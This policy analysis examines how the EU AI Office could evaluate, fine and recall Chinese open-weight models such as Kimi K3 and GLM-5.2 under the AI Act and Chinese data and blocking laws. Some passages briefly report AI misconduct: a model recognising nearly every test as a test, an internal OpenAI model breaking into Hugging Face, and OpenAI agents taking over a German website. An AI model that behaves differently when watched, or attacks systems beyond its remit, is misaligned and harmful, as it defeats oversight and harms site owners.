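A test's set-up can change its results. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in the joint one. Its scores on mathematics tests were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied. When Anzen Research, a small independent auditor, tested Kimi K3 for misaligned and manipulative behaviour, the results changed several-fold between two configurations. The model also recognised in nearly every case that it was being tested, and a model that behaves well under those conditions may behave differently with real users. A test that finds no misbehaviour is therefore weaker evidence than one in which the model completes a cyberattack.

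The AI Office should also be careful about relying on American tests of Chinese companies. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the US Congress, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He wrote that one director had lasted four days. On cyber ability, at least, UK AISI's separate tests support CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 is roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

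### The EU's own trials

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, have begun testing Chinese open-weight models themselves. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Politico report in which three officials confirmed the work.

The JRC's tests are part of a wider study that includes American and European models. According to a Commission spokesperson, the study examines the models' capabilities, limitations and risks. The JRC runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences.

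The testing is best described as general research. The Commission does not plan to use the models in its daily work, so this is not a trial before buying them. It does not appear to be an enforcement case either, as another official said that safety and security were not the main focus. Stanciuc said ENISA is testing "a couple" of Chinese models, but ENISA's remit is cybersecurity, not compliance with the AI Act.

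Neither body has published results. But the JRC is part of the Commission, which enforces Chapter V, so the Commission can already run Chinese models without their developers' involvement. Asking the JRC to test for systemic risks would be a fairly small step for the AI Office.

### What the weights do not reveal

Testing downloaded weights cannot show whether the developer tested the model before release. CAISI notes that Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests and kept the results private, or run none, and the published files would be the same either way.

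Z.ai said it would delay the public release of its next model by about two weeks to carry out more security checks and strengthen the safeguards, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Anyone with the weights can measure how strong the final safeguards are, but only Z.ai's records could show what the checks found or how much the safeguards improved during the delay.

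A tester also can't calculate how much computation went into training from the weights alone, because they don't include the number of training tokens. The tester could estimate that number from the model's performance, but developers differ so much in efficiency that the estimate would be too rough to show whether a model near the threshold, as K3 may be, exceeds it. A test could still help the Commission designate K3 on the basis of its capabilities.

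Finally, a developer may have versions that it never publishes. Z.ai planned to limit GLM-5.3's most sensitive cybersecurity functions at first to selected partners and verified users. If those customers received a different version, a test of the public weights would not cover it. Nor would it cover experimental models that a company uses only internally. Such models can also cause harm, as one of OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face.

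### Staff, experts and hardware

Commissioner Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds. The Next Web reports 36 staff in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. The two smaller figures are probably for the same unit, either at different times or with staff counted differently.

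Pour Demain recommended 160 staff by 2030, all of them supervising general-purpose models. That figure is best compared with the 40 or so people in the safety unit rather than with the whole Office, which has many other tasks.

Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, is the Office's lead scientific adviser. He researches how to verify and control AI systems, and his role includes model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission. The Office already works with external evaluators. The Commission plans to fund a separate "EU evaluation capacity" that would support the Office's regulatory work and cover cybersecurity, but does not expect it to be running until 2027.

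A model as large as Kimi K3 can fit on a single rented server. Its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, according to Park's *Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities Are Real* (2026), or half a byte for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters. The chips running K3 must hold all the weights in memory, even though the model uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and the newer B300 has 288. A standard server with eight H200s therefore has about 1.1 terabytes, which is too little for K3, but one with eight B300s has 2.3 terabytes, enough for the weights and the text the model is working on. Cloud companies rent out such servers, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* lists three programs that Moonshot recommends for running K3 on them.

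Running the tests is also cheap for a government agency. UK AISI estimates that one long simulated attack costs, at advertised prices, about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

Further training needs more equipment. By a common rule of thumb, retraining all of a model's parameters takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For K3 that comes to 45 terabytes, or about 20 servers with eight B300s each. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need much less, and abliteration needs less still. The AI Office could rent the machines for any of these methods. It would have more trouble hiring people who can design a convincing test of, say, whether a modified model helps a novice make a biological weapon.

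### A finding of risk or a finding of breach?

An outside test can be enough to establish a risk. Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk when an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it. That evaluation needs no input from the developer, but it must be formal, and the Commission must consult the Board. The JRC's research could therefore prompt a request under Article 93 but would not be enough to justify one.

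Proving a breach of Article 55 is harder, because much of that article concerns what the provider did. The Commission would have to show that a developer failed to evaluate its model properly. If the Office found that K3 could carry out a serious cyberattack, that alone would not prove a failure of testing, because Moonshot might have found this too, written a careful assessment and published the model anyway.

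A test comes closer to proving a breach of the duty to reduce risks. If a systemic-risk model helps to build attacks and never refuses, its provider will struggle to argue that its safeguards work. Article 55 sets no pass mark, though, so the provider could reply that defenders need the same abilities, or that more capable models were already available. The developers of closed models can monitor and block their users, which weakens the second argument. Even terrible results would not prove a breach of Article 55 if the model falls below the systemic-risk class, as GLM-5.2 may.

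In an early study in 2025, INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University, and the company LatticeFlow tested two small DeepSeek models with COMPL-AI, a set of 27 benchmarks meant to translate the AI Act into technical checks. DeepSeek had made the models by distilling R1 into versions of Meta's Llama (8 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen (14 billion). On cybersecurity, which here meant resistance to attempts to redirect a model or extract its hidden instructions, they ranked last of all the models tested. They also did poorly on bias but well on avoiding toxic content. INSAIT described the results as "serious compliance gaps". The results were a useful warning for companies considering these models, but the duties in Article 55 are very unlikely to apply to models this small.

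Outside tests could be more useful for checking what a developer has told the Commission. If Moonshot reported that K3 could not complete a network attack, but the Office's own copy completed one under the same conditions, the Commission would have grounds to suspect that the answer was incorrect or misleading. It can fine developers for such answers. CAISI used the same method less adversarially when it reproduced Z.ai's scores.

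Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the provider its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to respond. A developer would probably challenge how the Office configured its test, so the Office would need to document its set-up and show that it could match the developer's published results. It would also need to request the developer's own test records. If they show that the developer never looked for a danger the Office found easily, the Commission has a strong case under Article 55. If the developer refuses to provide them, the Commission can fine it for the refusal without proving anything about the tests.

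## Can a company in China be made to answer and to pay?

The European Commission can fine a Chinese developer on the same grounds as a French one, but it can collect the money only from property inside the EU. Chinese law also limits what the developer may tell a foreign regulator. Developers with a large European business have to satisfy both the EU and China, but others have much less reason to worry about the EU.

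### How large a fine can be

Article 101 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, gives four grounds for a fine. The provider of a general-purpose model must have intentionally or negligently:

- broken the rules that apply to it, including the testing duties in Article 55;
- ignored a request for documents or information, or given an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93, such as reducing a risk or withdrawing the model;
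- failed to give the Commission access to the model for an evaluation.

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher when turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €400 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million, and one with a turnover of €2 billion up to €60 million.

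Below that size, the smaller the company, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of its turnover. A start-up with €20 million in annual turnover could in theory be fined three quarters of it. For most other fines under the Act, a small company faces the lower of the two limits, but Article 101 has no such rule. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate and consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

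It is unclear whose turnover determines the maximum fine. EU competition law uses the turnover of the whole corporate group, but Article 101 mentions only the provider. Nanonoble is the named provider of MiniMax's M3 model. If only its sales counted, the maximum fine could be far lower than if the whole MiniMax group's sales did.

Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow for as long as a company fails to comply, but it does not give the Commission the power to impose them. A developer that ignores a request therefore probably risks a single fine, and the Commission would have to start again to impose another.

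A company cannot block a fine by staying silent. Under its procedural rules, the European Commission may disregard any reply to its preliminary findings that arrives after the deadline. The reply must be in an official EU language and no longer than 50 pages, not counting annexes.

The company can then challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Under the EU treaties, the company has two months to sue, plus ten days to allow for distance. It must still pay while the case is pending, although the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead until the court rules. If the company does not sue in time, the fine becomes final.

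### Collecting the money

Article 299 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Commission enforce a fine in any member state without a new trial. The Commission takes its decision to an authority designated by that state's government, which attaches an enforcement order after checking only that the decision is authentic. The Commission can then use the country's ordinary methods for collecting a debt, such as seizing money in a bank account. Only the Court of Justice can suspend enforcement, though local courts can hear complaints about how officials carry it out.

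None of this works in China. Chinese courts can recognise foreign civil judgments under a treaty or on the basis of reciprocity, but a Commission fine is a regulator's penalty and not a civil judgment. Courts in other countries, including the United States and Singapore, also generally refuse to collect penalties for a foreign government. The Commission therefore needs to find something in the EU that the developer owns or is owed:

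- **Subsidiaries.** The shares in a European subsidiary belong to its parent, so the Commission could have them seized to pay the parent's fine. The subsidiary's own money is harder to reach, because it is a separate company and the Commission may not have addressed the decision to it.
- **Customer payments.** A court can order a European customer that owes the developer money to pay the Commission instead. The same applies to a payment company in the EU that is holding the developer's card receipts.
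- **Cloud contracts.** A developer that rents servers in the EU does not own them, so there is little to seize except a prepaid balance. If it runs its own data centre and sells cloud services, the Commission could go after both the equipment and the fees.
- **Other property.** Bank accounts, patents and trade marks registered in the EU can also be worth money.

Alibaba has substantial operations in the EU. A Dutch company runs its shopping platform AliExpress there, its cloud business has data centres in Frankfurt, and its logistics arm has a hub at Liège airport in Belgium. The group's revenue in the year to March 2025 was 996 billion yuan, well over €100 billion, so the maximum fine could exceed €3 billion if the whole group's turnover counted. Alibaba has also dealt with the Commission before, which in June 2025 made a set of commitments by AliExpress binding under the Digital Services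 Act.

Even with Alibaba, the Commission would have to choose the right company to fine. If the provider of the Qwen models is a Chinese cloud subsidiary, it does not own the assets of AliExpress's Dutch company. The Commission might have to argue, as it does in competition cases, that the group acts as one business, and the AI Act does not clearly allow that. But Alibaba would probably pay before the argument reached a court, because it needs the Commission's goodwill in other cases.

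By contrast, a developer with no European presence might train its models in Beijing, publish the weights on Hugging Face and sell access from servers in Asia. Its European users pay small amounts by card, and it could have them pay an affiliate in another country instead, one that the Commission's decision does not name, so the Commission might at best intercept a few weeks of payments.

The developer's licence also affects how much money there is to collect, and the most open releases leave the least. Kimi K3's licence requires larger resellers to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. If a European cloud company owed Moonshot fees under such an agreement, the Commission could try to collect them. Companies that run DeepSeek's weights owe DeepSeek nothing, because the weights are released under the MIT licence.

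### Clearview's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs it collected online. Between 2022 and 2024, the data protection authorities of Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands fined it a total of €90.5 million. The French authority added €5.2 million because Clearview had not shown that it was complying with the original decision.

Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the Dutch decision unenforceable. The Dutch authority responded by looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, arguing that the company had largely ignored the European authorities. Austria has criminal penalties for some data protection breaches, so the managers could face consequences if they travelled to Europe.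 The AI Act gives the Commission no similar power over the people who run a model developer, because Article 101 covers only the provider.

National authorities fined Clearview, so Article 299 did not apply to their fines. Article 299 would have made little difference anyway, because an order valid in 27 countries is useful only if the company owns assets in one of them.

The Commission has five years to enforce an unpaid fine, counted from the day the decision becomes final. Each step that the Commission, or a member state acting at its request, takes to collect the money restarts the five years, and the procedural rules set no overall limit. A developer fined in 2027 that opened a Paris office in 2031 could still have to pay. MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, would also have to explain a large unpaid fine to their investors.

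The time limit for imposing a fine is stricter. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach. Requests for information restart that period too, but the total cannot exceed ten years, not counting any time when the matter is before the Court of Justice.

### When Chinese law forbids an answer

A Chinese developer that is willing to answer the AI Office may still need its own government's permission. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in mainland China to foreign "justice or law enforcement institutions" without official approval (DigiChina's translation, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). The law defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which includes a test report on a server in Hangzhou and an email about its results.

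A developer could argue that Article 36 does not apply to the Commission, because the Commission is not a police force or a court. The Chinese government is unlikely to agree. *FSR and Nuctech* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that the government cited the rules on sending data to foreign authorities when it objected in May 2026 to a Commission investigation of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners.

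A company that hands over data without approval risks a fine of 100,000 to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, the fine can reach 5 million yuan, or roughly €600,000, and the authorities can suspend the company's business or revoke its licences. They can also fine the responsible managers up to 500,000 yuan. The maximum EU fine is much higher, at least €15 million, but the Chinese authorities can collect their fines and close the business.

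Article 36 still leaves a willing company some options, including asking for approval. If the company keeps its test records in Singapore, they fall outside the wording of the ban, which covers data stored in mainland China, although moving them there after a request arrived would look like evasion. The company could also publish its test results, as some Chinese developers already do with their training-data summaries, since Article 36 covers handing data to foreign authorities. An authorised representative would also help, because it would hold a copy of the documentation in the EU before any request arrived.

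Article 36 also does not stop a company from testing its model. Moonshot could run every test that Article 55 requires without sending anything to the Commission. It might cite Chinese law to explain why it had not shared its results, but it could not use that law to excuse not having run the tests.

### The ban on assisting foreign investigations

China's government added a broader rule in April 2026. *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations*, by the law firm White & Case, dates it to 7 April, and the state news agency Xinhua reported its publication on 13 April. Article 6, in Sinocism's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026), lets the Ministry of Justice and other agencies decide whether a foreign measure is improper, based on whether it violates international law, whether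 the conduct has an appropriate connection to the foreign country, and whether the measure harms China's interests or those of its citizens and companies. The ministry can then announce its decision, and nobody may carry out such a measure or help to do so.

The ministry has used this power against the Commission at least twice. On 15 May 2026, it barred everyone, with immediate effect, from assisting the investigation of Nuctech over possible Chinese subsidies, according to Yang (2026), in *China hits back in EU subsidy probe dispute*. The ministry complained that the Commission had demanded broad and unnecessary information located in China, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *Nuctech Case And A Clash Between China's Anti-Extraterritorial Blocking Rules*.

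On 19 August, the ministry issued a similar ban over JD.com, a Chinese online retailer. JD.com wants to buy Ceconomy, the German owner of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn, and the Commission was examining whether foreign subsidies had distorted the deal. China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026) quotes a ministry spokesperson promising countermeasures "if the EU persists in its approach".

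Both cases fall under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, an EU law on companies that receive money from governments outside the EU. There is no public sign of a similar announcement about the AI Act, even though several Chinese companies had received requests from the AI Office by October. But the ministry could easily adapt its complaint. A request for Moonshot's safety records also concerns information in China, and Moonshot could call the request broad. K3's availability in Europe would not necessarily help the Commission either, since Nuctech sells scanners there and JD.com is trying to buy a German company.

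A developer that did not want to answer the Commission could seek a ban on answering, because Article 6 lets organisations propose that the ministry examine a foreign measure. Under a ban, a developer could still apply for an exemption, stating its reasons and how much it needed to disclose. The Chinese government decides in both cases, and it may care more about trade with Europe than about safety tests.

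The same rule might prevent a company from paying a fine, because payment arguably helps to carry out the foreign measure. The announcements on Nuctech and JD.com concern investigative steps, so the ministry would probably need to issue a new announcement to cover a fine. The EU cannot easily object to such laws in principle, because its own 1996 blocking statute forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions.

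### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed new limits on exporting AI technology. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Announcement No. 48, 2026), the official text, contains both a draft and a rule that already applies.

The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to China's list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the draft would ban the export of 14 of the 40, including AI that writes and mutates malicious code by itself. The other 26, including AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, would need a licence.

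A social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV described which large models China's draft export controls would cover (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). A model would come under the controls if its training took more than 10^26 operations, if it had more than 2 trillion parameters, or if its capabilities ranked in the world's top ten. Models trained on data the Chinese government classifies as "important" would need a licence whatever their size, and the draft would ban exports of models trained on "core" data, such as data about national security.

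The draft's computing threshold is ten times the one at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, so a Chinese model could be subject to the EU's testing duties and still be far below the draft's threshold. This is probably true of Kimi K3, but its 2.8 trillion parameters exceed the draft's separate limit on size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, does not exceed the size limit, though the draft might still cover it because of its capabilities.

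K3 should escape the controls because the draft excludes technology in the public domain, and Moonshot has already published the model's weights. Its successor would not be public before release, but the draft promises open-source releases an automatic licence, which the ministry expects to issue almost as soon as a company reports the export. China could, however, stop issuing these licences automatically. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, reports that Chinese officials had already discussed in July limiting foreign access to the most advanced models.

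The registration requirement already applies. Since 16 October, a company has had to register before transferring abroad any technology on the draft list. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), this covers selling the technology to a foreign company, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of its owner to a foreigner. It also covers unfinished transfers that had already begun. The company must name the recipient and the country, describe the technology and its purpose, and estimate the value of the deal.

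The announcement describes registration as a reporting step, but it may work more like a permit. The account linked to CCTV said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied when Reuters asked about this.

The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. There is no public sign that the ministries had adopted a final version by early December, so registration applies for now, and the licences and bans remain proposals.

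| Chinese rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Approval before giving foreign authorities data stored in China | In force since September 2021 |
| Ban on assisting foreign measures that China considers improper | In force since April 2026, with known announcements on Nuctech and JD.com |
| Registration before transferring listed AI technology abroad | In force since 16 October 2026 |
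| Licences for exporting the largest models | Draft |
| Automatic licences for open-source releases | Draft |
| Ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code by itself | Draft |

These controls could affect how the AI Office tests a model that is not public. The ministry says that running a restricted model on somebody else's servers abroad counts as exporting it, but offering it through a programming interface or a website does not, so a developer could give the Commission's testers access that way. If the Commission asked for a copy of unpublished weights, as its procedural rules allow, the developer might have to register the transfer now and obtain a licence later.

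A developer may build special tools or a modified version of its model to test how well the model attacks computers. If those could write malicious code by themselves, the proposed ban might also prevent the developer from sending them to Brussels, even though they would be some of the best evidence of how it had tested.

### What the EU courts have said about Nuctech

The Nuctech case is the nearest thing to a precedent for a Chinese developer that cites Chinese law to resist the Commission. In April 2024, Commission officials arrived unannounced at the company's offices in Poland and the Netherlands. They asked the two subsidiaries for access to the email accounts of EU-based staff whose messages were stored on the group's servers in China. Nuctech refused, citing China's data security law.

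The subsidiaries asked the EU's General Court, which hears such cases first, to suspend the inspection decision and the requests for the emails. The court's president refused on 12 August 2024 in the order *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024). The Vice-President of the Court of Justice rejected their appeal on 21 March 2025.

To get a suspension, a company must show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the final judgment. According to Simmons & Simmons, the Court of Justice treated possible Chinese fines as essentially financial damage, which a company can usually recover later. Nuctech also warned of criminal penalties and the loss of its business licences, but the court found these claims unsupported or too uncertain.

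A developer relying on Chinese law would therefore need better evidence than Nuctech's, ideally a written refusal from the Chinese authorities after it had asked for approval. The law firm A&O Shearman similarly suggests in *EU Foreign Subsidy Regulation* that Chinese companies may have to seek exemptions at home or risk penalties in both China and the EU. After the May 2026 announcement, Nuctech could now cite an explicit ban, which did not exist when the courts refused to suspend the requests.

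The first order decided only whether to suspend the requests temporarily. Some lawyers, perhaps rightly, read more into it. Junck, Simon and colleagues write that EU subsidiaries can lawfully be required to give access to accounts and data held by a parent company abroad, and they expect consequences for other EU laws.

The main case will decide whether they were lawful. According to the summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Nuctech argues that the Commission had no power to demand information from a company outside the EU, and that obeying would have forced the group to break Chinese law, including criminal law. Nuctech's law firm, VBB, reports in *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) that its lawyers argued the case before the General Court on 14 April 2026. The court had not ruled by mid-June, and there is no public sign of a judgment since.

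### Why a presence in the EU matters

Nuctech had offices that officials could enter and employees who could log in to the Chinese servers. The Foreign Subsidies Regulation lets inspectors see any information the inspected company can access, so the dispute is about what a company in the EU must retrieve from outside it. If a developer has no company in the EU, officials have no one there to inspect.

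The case of Temu, the Chinese-owned shopping platform, shows what the Commission can do when a company has an office in the EU. Officials inspected Temu's premises in Ireland in December 2025. In July 2026, the Commission formally accused the Irish business and its parent, PDD Holdings, of failing to cooperate with requests about their management, IT systems and records, according to Patašiūtė and Prakapavičius (2026) of the law firm Sorainen.

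Even a developer with a European office would be in a different position from Nuctech or Temu, because the Commission cannot inspect premises in cases about general-purpose models. A request under Article 91 goes to the provider, which may be the parent company in China. A judgment that subsidiaries must give access to their parent's files would help most if the Commission could show that the subsidiary was itself a provider.

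The Commission has a stronger claim to question companies outside the EU under the AI Act than it has in the Nuctech case. Nuctech disputes that the Commission may question such companies at all, but the Act expressly covers providers in other countries. If Moonshot had placed K3 on the EU market, it would therefore find it hard to argue that the Commission had no right to ask about the model. If it still refused to answer, the Commission could fine it for the refusal as well as for any poor testing, but would need to find assets in the EU to collect either fine.

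## What does withdrawal mean once the weights are public?

The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a dangerous model. A developer that hosts its model can comply within hours by cutting off access from the EU, but one that has published the weights cannot withdraw the copies other people already hold. The Commission therefore has much more influence before a developer publishes the weights than afterwards.

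### What the Commission can request

Article 93, in the European Commission's online text, allows three kinds of request "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, such as writing missing documentation or appointing an authorised representative;
- measures to mitigate a systemic risk, if a formal evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
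- restricting the model's supply on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The first item leaves out Article 55, which contains the testing duties. Read literally, it lets the Commission request a missing training-data summary but not a missing test for dangerous capabilities. The preamble is broader, since the passage in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* refers to enforcing "the obligations" in general through such requests. But a preamble cannot add a power that the article omits, so a developer would have a reasonable argument for refusing a request to run more tests. The Commission could still fine the developer for breaching Article 55, or run its own evaluation of the model and then request mitigation.

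The Commission does not need an evaluation before it seeks a model's withdrawal or recall, although it would have to justify such a drastic step. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes withdrawal and recall as measures for serious cases.

"Request" sounds optional, but because a refusal can lead to a fine, a request under Article 93 is close to an order.

The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. In it, the provider of a systemic-risk model can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its conduct, without a finding that it broke the law.

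The European Commission's procedural rules allow it to reopen a closed case if the provider breaks its commitments, the measures prove ineffective, or the model's systemic risks change significantly. An open-weight model's risks could easily change that much, for example if somebody found a cheap way to restore an ability that the developer had removed.

### The right to be heard, and urgent cases

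Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), the EU's general law on checking products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the provider how to challenge it. It must also give the provider at least 10 working days to comment beforehand. If the matter is too urgent for that, the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

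The procedural rules, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, give the Commission a faster option. It can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. It can do this only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and if it makes a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that a breach seems likely on first examination.

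A developer might go to court to challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures. The AI Act's articles on model providers do not mention such measures, whereas an article of the Digital Services Act expressly allows them. The Commission created the power in rules meant to settle the details of evaluations and fines, and a court could decide that it went too far. It is also unclear whether the Commission could fine a developer just for disobeying an interim order. The European Commission's text of Article 101 lists failure to comply with measures requested under Article 93 as grounds for a fine, but does not mention interim measures.

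### The wording was written for systems

In the European Commission's text, Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure that aims to return a system to the provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. The AI Omnibus did not extend either definition to models.

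A court would probably apply the Act's definitions of withdrawal and recall to models by analogy, because the words "withdraw or recall the model" in Article 93 would otherwise mean nothing. The Commission could avoid the argument by requesting a restriction on making the model available instead, since the Act's definition of "making available on the market" does cover models.

Under this analogy, an open-weight developer that made a serious effort to withdraw or recall a model could say it had complied even if thousands of copies survived, because both definitions depend on what a measure aims to do. A recall concerns deployers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so somebody running a model at home might fall outside the recall.

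The definition is unusual because it includes disabling. Under the EU's general product law (Regulation 2019/1020, consolidated text), a recall aims only to get a product back from its end users. Returning a file makes little sense because the user can keep a copy. Disabling a model would make sense if the developer could do it remotely, but published weights normally contain no mechanism for that.

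The other difficulty is that Article 93 covers only requests to providers. It does not give the Commission power over a company that hosts someone else's weights or a business that has downloaded them.

### Has the Commission ever used this power?

On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing the news agency AFP). He was answering questions about OpenAI's agents. Researchers had revealed that thousands of these agents took over a German website in May, and there were reports of attacks on about ten other sites (El Financiero, *Incidentes de OpenAI levantan alertas en la Comisión Europea*). The threat therefore concerned companies that control the servers their models run on and could withdraw the models quickly.

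The EU has continued to stress its power to have models withdrawn. In October, it defended the Act as strong enough because companies face huge fines "or even bans", according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Chinese developers have had notice too, as the business outlet Yicai reported in August that the AI Office could require providers to take models down (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

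There is no public sign that the Commission had requested a restriction, withdrawal or recall by early December 2026. Stanciuc reports that the Commission said then that it had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic. Private dialogues could have produced less visible concessions, but a model's disappearance from the EU market would be hard to hide.

### A recall of Kimi K3

Suppose the AI Office evaluates Kimi K3 in early 2027 and concludes that it makes serious cyberattacks much easier. The Commission requests a recall, and Moonshot agrees to do everything it can.

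| What Moonshot could do | What would continue |
|---|---|
| Take down its own download pages | Existing copies and other people's uploads |
| Stop its hosted service in the EU | Other companies' services running K3 |
| Publish a stricter licence | Probably, the rights of people who received K3 under the old one |
| End its agreements with large resellers | Use by smaller companies, which need no agreement |
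| Hold back its next model | Use of K3 itself |

The Commission's power concerns the EU market, so Moonshot might not have to take its download pages down worldwide and could try to block only European visitors. Hugging Face has a setting that refuses access from the EU, which Meta used for Llama 4. In *Free, Open, and Untouchable?*, Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) points out that Europeans could get the restricted Llama models from Ollama, a service that distributes models for people to run on their own machines. He wrongly describes Meta's own restriction as an EU ban, but he is right that it was easy to get around.

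Changing the licence would have limited effect. Apache 2.0, which Tencent and Alibaba have used, expressly makes its copyright permission irrevocable. Stricter terms would also be hard to preserve across later copies of the model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), a study of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, found that licences tend to become more permissive as people modify models, often in violation of the original terms.

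Moonshot could restrict larger resellers of K3, at least in the European market, by refusing to sign or renew the separate agreements that K3's licence requires of them. DeepSeek could not do this with V4, because V4's licence requires no such agreements. K3's commercial condition almost certainly disqualifies it from the open-source exemption, but would also make a recall more effective.

The model's size also helps enforcement, but only by limiting who can run it. K3's 1.4 terabytes fit on an ordinary 2-terabyte drive and download in a little over three hours on a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so many people could afford to keep a copy. Few own a server large enough to run it, however, so most would depend on a cloud company. A small model that runs on a laptop would be much harder to suppress.

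People can also quantise a large model or distil it into a smaller one. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer digits, which reduces the memory needed, with some loss of quality. Moonshot could not withdraw quantised or distilled versions of K3, and a distilled model does not contain K3's weights.

### How quickly copies and variants spread

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. About a week later, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, counted more than 500 models that others had derived from it. Together they had 2.5 million downloads, five times as many as the original. The Commission's ordinary procedure gives a provider at least 10 working days to comment on a proposed measure, so even an immediate request would have come too late to prevent those first derivatives and downloads.

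Some of the variants came from established companies. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer questions that the Chinese government censors. An order to DeepSeek would not have bound Perplexity, the only company that could take the variant down. DeepSeek would probably still have been legally responsible for it, because Perplexity's extra training was probably too small to make Perplexity the provider under the Commission's guidelines.

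Chinese models now account for a large share of open-weight model downloads and adaptations. In *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), Longpre and colleagues analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for about 17% of downloads and American developers for about 16%. Individuals and community groups, many of whom compress or adapt other people's models, accounted for much of the rest. A Stanford University policy brief from December 2025 reported that 63% of the new derivative models uploaded that September were built on Chinese ones.

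In its own spring 2026 review, Hugging Face put the Chinese share of the previous year's downloads higher, at 41%, and counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. The gap between 17% and 41% is too large to be growth alone, so the two counts probably classify models differently.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. An automated program may inflate the count by fetching the same file hundreds of times, while a cloud company may download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. None of these figures show how many copies are in the EU. Cerqueira Da Costa writes that 88% of Chinese open models are accessible there, but does not explain how the models were selected. The number of derivatives is more useful for judging how hard a recall would be, because each derivative is a separate file that somebody would have to find and take down.

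### Models that developers tried to take back

Microsoft's WizardLM-2 is the closest precedent for a safety withdrawal. A research team at the company published the model in April 2024 and took it down about a day later, saying it had accidentally skipped a required test for toxic output. Other users had already copied the weights and uploaded them again, as the model's Apache 2.0 license allowed. Commercial services kept offering the largest version long afterwards.

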